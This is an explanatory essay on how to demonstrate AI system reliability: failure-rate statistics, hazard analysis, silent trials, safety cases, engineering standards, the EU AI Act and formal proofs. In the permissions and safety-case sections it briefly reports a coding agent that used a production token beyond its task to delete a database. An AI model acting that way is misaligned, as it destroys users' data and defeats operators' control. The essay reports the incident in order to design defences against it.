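A single failure during testing raises the number of trials needed by more than half. Showing that a system's failure rate is below 1%, for example, takes 300 trials if none fail and about 474 if one does. A system also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. Even at 0.1%, the chance is only 74%.

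Small tests are weak evidence of reliability. Ontario tested each AI scribe on two simulated appointments. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but by the exact formula, a scribe that wrote two perfect notes could still have a failure rate as high as 78%, at 95% confidence.

The tester also has to notice the failures. If reviewers catch only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. In medical notes and legal research, a failure can look like good work. Checking 3,000 legal answers at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, and a tired reviewer will miss some errors.

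### Hundreds of millions of miles and a billion hours

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need:

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death

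A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This is the easiest case because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive until about 96 people had died. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

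Showing reliability takes much less driving when the event is more common. Injuries were about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so four million miles without an injury would be enough for the same comparison. Waymo's 127 million miles can therefore support a firm conclusion about injuries but a weaker one about deaths.

Rabanser and colleagues cite a much stricter standard from aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and under the rule of three, a system would have to run for three times that long without a failure to show that it meets the target. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the test would still take 34 years.

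In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined whether reliability could be shown with less testing. One method they considered was to fix faults as testing found them, then extrapolate from the falling failure rate. This takes about as long as testing the finished system, because the last faults are the rarest and it takes that long to estimate how often they occur.

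Redundancy was another way engineers hoped to avoid so much testing. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and each version fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, all three versions should fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Redundancy works well for physical parts that wear out at random, but programmers can find the same part of a problem difficult and make related mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. To rely on the one-in-a-billion figure, engineers would have to show that their own versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that showing this would take as much testing as the engineers were trying to avoid.

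They did not conclude that such reliable software is impossible. A program might well have no fatal faults, but testing alone can't show that its failure rate is so low.

### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three is valid only if the trials resemble actual use, the failures are independent, and the system stays the same. Deployed AI systems often meet none of these conditions.

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a city's chatbot answers 3,000 test questions correctly, which puts the limit at 0.1%. If only 60 of those questions concern housing law, the limit for that subject is 5%. Once tenants hear about the chatbot and half of all questions are about housing, the same software could fail on around 2.5% of all questions without contradicting the test.

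Correlated errors make a test look larger than it is. A tester who runs 100 tasks ten times each has 1,000 results, but if an agent nearly always succeeds or fails on the same tasks, the repeats add little. If ρ measures how strongly runs of the same task agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement, and *m* is the number of runs per task, the results are worth roughly this many independent trials:

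n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ at 0.6, the 1,000 results provide about as much evidence as 156 independent ones. A test with no failures would then show only that the failure rate is below about 1.9%, instead of 0.3%. Running more tasks once each would give better evidence than repeating the same ones, although only repeats can measure consistency.

AI systems that check each other catch fewer errors if they tend to miss the same ones. If three reviewers each miss one error in 100, independently, all three will miss only one in a million. Three copies of the same model are likely to miss many of the same errors, so the true figure could be close to one in 100. Models from different companies may also miss some of the same errors, because developers train them on much of the same text.

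Software updates can invalidate a clean record, because the record applies only to the version tested. Suppose a company wants to show that a coding agent destroys data in fewer than one session in 100,000. At 5,000 sessions a day, it needs 60 days without an incident. If the vendor replaces the model every month, the company never completes a test of any version. Customers who use a model over the internet may not know when it has changed.

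Evidence from before an update keeps some of its value if the update is small, but the size of a change is not a reliable sign of its effects. Waymo's school bus fault came from a release that changed how its cars predicted the movements of other road users.

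## What engineers would require before high-stakes use

Because testing alone can't show that software is reliable enough for an airliner, aviation regulators also examine its design. Before the aircraft carries passengers, the manufacturer has to explain, to the regulator's satisfaction, what could go wrong, how bad each failure would be and what prevents it. The more harm a failure could do, the rarer it has to be. Under American guidance for airliners, a failure that greatly adds to the crew's workload may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, one that could kill a few people on board once in ten million, and one that could destroy the aircraft once in a billion.

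Other dangerous industries work in much the same way. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets response times that a reactor's computers must meet and models thousands of ways a reactor could fail. AI developers more often release a product that does well on average, then fix what users complain about. That is a sensible way to improve a photo filter, but a sepsis alarm released this way is in effect being tested on its first few hundred patients.

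### Operating conditions and tolerable failure rates

An engineer would want to know where a system is allowed to run and how often it is allowed to fail there. Zillow could have limited its algorithm to standardized houses in a few cities, and stopped buying whenever renovation delays meant a house would take more than four months to resell. When renovations backed up in 2021, that rule might have halted purchases before the company's stock of houses grew so large. New York could have limited its chatbot to topics on which staff had checked the answers.

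A system's operating conditions also show which cases it doesn't cover. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model isn't meant for use in the first hour of a stay without a blood count, so a hospital that adopts it needs another way to monitor new arrivals for sepsis.

A tolerable rate has to be a number. Suppose a driverless fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week over a 36-week school year, and the city will accept one violation a year:

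tolerable rate = 1 / (5,000 × 36) = 1 in 180,000

By the rule of three, the company would need 540,000 encounters without a violation to demonstrate this, which would take three school years. It can't collect that many before launch, so it also needs evidence from the design.

### Hazard analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangers in systems that software and people control together. Thomas (2020) sets out its four steps in *STPA Introduction*. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, identify commands that could be unsafe, and work out what might cause each one.

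Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) illustrates the third step with an aircraft's automatic brakes. Braking is right after landing and dangerous during a normal take-off, so an analyst has to state the context in which a command is unsafe. The handbook gives four ways a command can be unsafe, and the analyst considers all four for every command. One command in a Waymo car is to hold still near a school bus with its red lights flashing:

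| How a command can be unsafe | The command to hold still |
|---|---|
| The system doesn't give it | The car drives past the bus without stopping |
| The system gives it when it causes a hazard | The car stops on a railway crossing because there is a bus ahead |
| The system gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car brakes only after it has reached the children |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car moves off while the lights are still flashing |

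Waymo's recall concerned a command that ended too soon. In the fourth step, the analyst would ask why the software might release the brakes early. The software might wrongly predict that the bus is leaving, prioritize getting out of the bus's way, or accept a wrong answer from a remote assistant. An analyst who had listed the second cause would have had a reason to test that feature beside a loading bus before each release.

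Such a table is easy to fill in after the event. STPA helps because it makes analysts ask about commands that end too soon, even if nobody is worried about them. Analysts can still miss the context that matters, and a car has many commands and contexts. But STPA can find some problems that component tests would miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component is operating properly.

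### Independent trials, with the system silent first

In a silent trial, a system receives live data and records its output without showing it to anyone. A hospital that runs one gets results for its own patients, and the vendor can't choose the cases. The alerts also can't prompt the orders that researchers later use to identify sepsis.

Such a trial can be short. A hospital needs roughly 96 sepsis cases to measure an alarm's sensitivity to within about ten percentage points. A hospital with 500 stays a week and Michigan's 4.1% sepsis rate would have that many in five weeks. A trial of that length would probably have shown that many alerts from version 1 of Epic's model came after doctors had begun treatment.

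Silent trials are less useful when deployment changes the data. If Zillow had calculated offers without sending them, it would not have learned which owners would accept, and the overpayment came from that selection. It needed a small live trial instead. If resale prices differ from the algorithm's estimates with a standard deviation of 10%, Zillow could measure the average overpayment to within about one percentage point from 400 purchases. It would still learn little about a falling market unless prices fell during the trial.

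A silent trial can't show how people respond to a system either. A hospital could then show staff the alerts for some patients and not for others, as MetroHealth did, before turning them on everywhere.

### Permissions, reversible actions and a safe state

Under the principle of least privilege, security engineers give each person or program only the access its job requires. PocketOS's agent needed to change code on the staging site. If it had run under an account that could not read the file containing the production token, it could not have used that token to delete the database, whatever it had guessed about the volume.

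Some jobs do require dangerous permissions. For those, the engineer would make the action reversible, as Railway does by delaying deletions for 48 hours. An email can't be unsent after someone has read it, so an agent that writes to customers might hold its messages in a queue for ten minutes, or need a person's approval for the most important ones.

A safe state is a condition a system can switch to when something goes wrong. For a train, this usually means stopping. For a driverless car, the safe state depends on the situation, since the car should stay still beside a bus that is loading but not on a railway crossing. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian while carrying out a manoeuvre that is normally safe. Software that writes can more easily reach a safe state by marking what is missing. A medical scribe can write "inaudible" in place of the patient's answer about allergies, and a legal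 research tool can report that it found no case on the point. The user then has more work to do but knows about the gap.

### Testing the human fallback

If a company relies on people to catch a system's errors, it should measure how many they catch:

errors that remain = errors the system makes × (1 − share that people catch)

Suppose an AI scribe makes a serious error in 30% of its notes. If doctors catch nine in ten of these errors, 3% of notes still contain one, and if they catch half, 15% do. Ontario's minister answered concerns about scribes by saying that doctors make the final decision, but nobody had measured what share of the errors doctors catch.

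Airports test whether screeners notice weapons by occasionally inserting an image of one into the X-ray of a real bag and recording whether the screener catches it. A health system could put known errors into notes of simulated appointments and ask doctors to review them at their usual speed. Waymo could add recordings of loading buses to the questions its remote assistants answer, and check whether they answer less accurately after a long run of cases in which "No" was correct. If the catch rate is low, the organization has to redesign the reviewers' job or stop relying on human review as a safeguard.

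### Monitoring, withdrawal and updates

Koopman asks how a driverless car company should decide whether to suspend service when its cars are breaking the law. He suggests something like the points system for human drivers, so that repeated violations would force the company to stop operating or avoid certain conditions. It is better to set the limit before launch, when no revenue depends on it. A city might, for example, require the cars to keep away from school buses after three violations in a month, until an outside tester confirms a repair.

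At the rate Austin's school district reported, Waymo's cars would have reached that limit in about two weeks. But nobody in the district was looking for violations yet, so a withdrawal rule also needs monitoring that doesn't depend on chance discovery.

Incident reports also let others learn from a failure. Koopman argues that an NTSB investigation benefits the whole industry because the board publishes recommendations, while a company that repairs its own software can keep the lesson to itself.

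After an update, a company needs new evidence, and it can get some of it cheaply by running the new version alongside the old one without letting the new one control the system. Before releasing its August 2025 software, Waymo could have listed every moment when the new version would have moved and the old one would have waited. A cluster of those moments near school buses would have been a warning, provided that somebody had thought to sort the list by whether a school bus was nearby. The earlier hazard analysis supplies the categories for this sorting.

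### A short safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company like PocketOS might write one before letting a coding agent work on its staging site. The overall claim could be that no mistake by the agent will make customers lose more than an hour of bookings.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
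|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't delete production data | Its account lacks permission | Staff attempt every kind of deletion from that account, and all fail | A file the agent can read contains a more powerful token |
| The company can restore deleted data | Another provider holds an hourly backup, which the agent's account can't reach | Staff restore the whole database every month | The same credentials can delete the backup |
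| Staff would notice a loss within minutes | An alarm sounds if the number of bookings drops | Staff delete test bookings, and the alarm sounds each time | The agent alters bookings without deleting them |
| These claims remain true | Staff repeat the checks after any change to the model, accounts or hosting | Dated test records | A supplier makes a change without telling the company |

Safety engineers call such doubts defeaters. Writing them down gives a reviewer something to look for. At PocketOS, a reviewer could have found both the exposed token and the backups stored on the same volume as the data.

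The evidence concerns what the agent's account can delete, not how well the model behaves. Checking those permissions takes an afternoon, whereas showing by testing alone that the agent almost never destroys data would take a very large number of sessions. This shortcut works only because the claim is limited to data destruction. The agent could still introduce a bug that charges customers twice, and the company would need a separate argument about how it reviews code to address that risk.

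### Three safety standards

*IEC 61508*, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, such as an automatic shutdown in a chemical plant. Engineers assess each risk and give the protective function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For functions that act only when needed, level 1 requires fewer than one failure in ten demands and level 4 fewer than one in 10,000. By the same reasoning, if agents tried to delete a production database ten times a year and the host's deletion delay failed once in 1,000 attempts, a deletion would get through about once a century.

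The standard also prescribes methods for specifying, writing and reviewing software, with stricter methods at higher levels. These suit code that delays deletions better than they suit a language model, because an engineer can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it serves but can't tell which of a model's billions of parameters keep it from deleting a database. The standard's software part advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. In practice, engineers can put a conventional protective function around the learned system and apply the standard to that function.

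*ISO 21448*, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, fits learned systems better. It covers road vehicles that become dangerous although nothing has broken, for example because a camera can't recognise an unusual object. Developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then try to reduce the known hazards and search for unknown ones. A loading school bus was a known situation, but its combination with the new predictions and the rule about making way was apparently an unknown hazard. Developers can't use the standard to work out how many such combinations they have yet to find.

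*UL 4600*, first published in 2020, applies to autonomous products such as driverless cars and allows for machine learning. Koopman led its drafting. The standard requires a safety case, an independent assessment, and measurements after launch to check that the case's claims are still true. It also contains long lists of hazards for developers to consider. But it sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles, so much depends on how demanding the assessor is.

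All three standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

### Medical device rules and the EU AI Act

In the United States, software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment can be a medical device, which usually needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis for its advice themselves. In 2022, FDA guidance excluded alarms for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis from the exemption. Epic had released its first sepsis model in 2018.

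Under a 2022 law, the FDA can also approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes. The manufacturer describes what it intends to change and how it will test each change, and can then make those updates without a new application. This is close to what an engineer would want for a model that hospitals retrain on their own patients.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep records, design for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. They must also monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't set a tolerable failure rate, so technical standards will have to supply much of the detail.

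The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies access to the technical standards before they have to comply.

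The Act's bans on certain practices and its rules for general-purpose models already apply, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. The amendment kept the August 2026 start date for most transparency duties.

Systems on the market before the new dates generally don't have to meet the high-risk requirements until their design changes significantly. This spares companies from redoing old work, but it also gives them a reason to leave old designs unchanged. It is also hard to judge in advance whether a change is significant. The change in Waymo's predictions may have looked like an ordinary improvement until cars began to pass school buses.

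If companies had sold the six systems in Europe, probably only the sepsis alarm would clearly have been high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses covers AI that helps judges, but not research tools for lawyers, and it doesn't mention house pricing or coding agents. Driverless cars come mainly under separate vehicle rules. A scribe's status depends on whether it counts as a medical device, which is less likely if it only writes notes.

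### What formal proof can add

A formal proof can cover every input within stated limits, while a test covers only the inputs someone tried. Engineers write the required property in mathematical language, and a computer checks each step of the proof that the program has it. Until recently, this took so much expert work that it was impractical for most projects.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. The researchers turned these tests into mathematical statements that no input would cause a crash, and Claude wrote the proofs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает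 технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries, for all inputs under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The guarantee holds for a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. It doesn't rule out other kinds of bug, or faults in other parts of the libraries.

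Everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash, which makes that property easy to state. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard, which was possible because the standard defines correct output. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) makes the general point that an engineer needs a property before verifying it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a verification company, argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions.

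Parts of the six failures do have such properties. An engineer could try to prove that no request from a staging account can delete a production volume. Waymo could try to prove that its planning software never releases the brakes while the perception software reports a school bus with its signals on. If the August release broke that rule, the attempted proof would have failed and exposed the conflict.

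The proof would not show that the perception software recognises every school bus. That would require a mathematical definition of which camera images contain one, including buses in fog or half hidden by a truck. People can recognise a bus without being able to write that definition, which is why developers train software on examples. Nobody can mathematically define when a medical note is faithful to a conversation or when a court decision supports a lawyer's point either. Software can also be proven to meet a specification that is itself wrong. If engineers had specified that a car must always make way for a bus, a computer could have verified Waymo's fault as correct behaviour.

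### When delay costs lives

All these requirements take time to meet, and a useful system helps nobody until it is deployed. The best-known version of this argument is *The Enemy of Good* by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, which RAND summarises in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). They modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, driverless cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, improve as they cover more miles, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in all 500.

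The argument is persuasive for Waymo, whose cars crash much less than human drivers do. Taking all of them off the road because of the school buses would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented. But RAND's example compares starting now with waiting 20 years, while a silent trial can take weeks.

The argument also assumes that the system is better than people from the start. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached that point. For version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, the assumption would have been wrong, at least for the task of warning doctors before they suspected sepsis. Early release carries a further risk, which Kalra raised herself: a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry and cost the most lives of all. She thought the right time was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. (Her husband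 ran a driverless vehicle company at the time, though RAND says that this did not influence the work.)

How long a trial is worth depends on the chance that the system does harm. Take a hospital alarm that would save 12 lives a year if it works. A two-month trial then costs two lives. If the alarm instead distracts staff and causes 12 deaths a year, and nobody notices for three years, skipping the trial costs 36 lives. With *q* as the chance that it is harmful, the trial saves lives on balance when:

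36 × q > 2 × (1 − q), so q > 5.3%

These figures are invented, and the result assumes that the trial would reveal the harm. Strong evidence from similar hospitals would lower *q* and could justify a shorter trial. The trial should be longer if the only evidence for the alarm is the vendor's own figures.

### Models with no fixed operating conditions

Nobody can list all the conditions in which people will use a general-purpose language model, or analyse the hazards of every task they might give it, but a deployer usually has a particular use in mind. For example, people can use Whisper to transcribe any recording, but a medical scribe built on it transcribes appointments in certain languages and specialties. A health system can test the scribe on those appointments, so the safety case covers the scribe rather than the underlying model.

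This works less well for a general assistant that millions of people use for their own purposes. Limits on permissions still help, because an account without permission to delete a database can't do so even during an unforeseen task. Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to the most advanced models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed a deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. That is a reasonable aim, but a developer can meet it only by knowing what the model can do, which is hard to establish. Engineers would therefore have to accept more uncertainty with a general assistant than with a scribe, or prevent it from taking irreversible actions.

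### When paperwork replaces safety

A safety case can also be worthless. In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after a fuel leak, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Most of the people who prepared it had already assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years.

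AI deployments can fail in the same way. Ontario had a formal process for choosing AI medical scribes but gave accuracy very little weight. A rule that a doctor reviews every note looks good in a safety case even if doctors skim the notes.

The Nimrod would have been no safer without a safety case, since the fuel leak would still have been there and nobody would have had to look for it. A better remedy is to pay somebody outside the project to try to refute the case, and to give them access to the system as well as the documents. The assessor can then attempt a deletion, restore a backup or plant an error in a note, and get results that don't depend on how well the company wrote its case.
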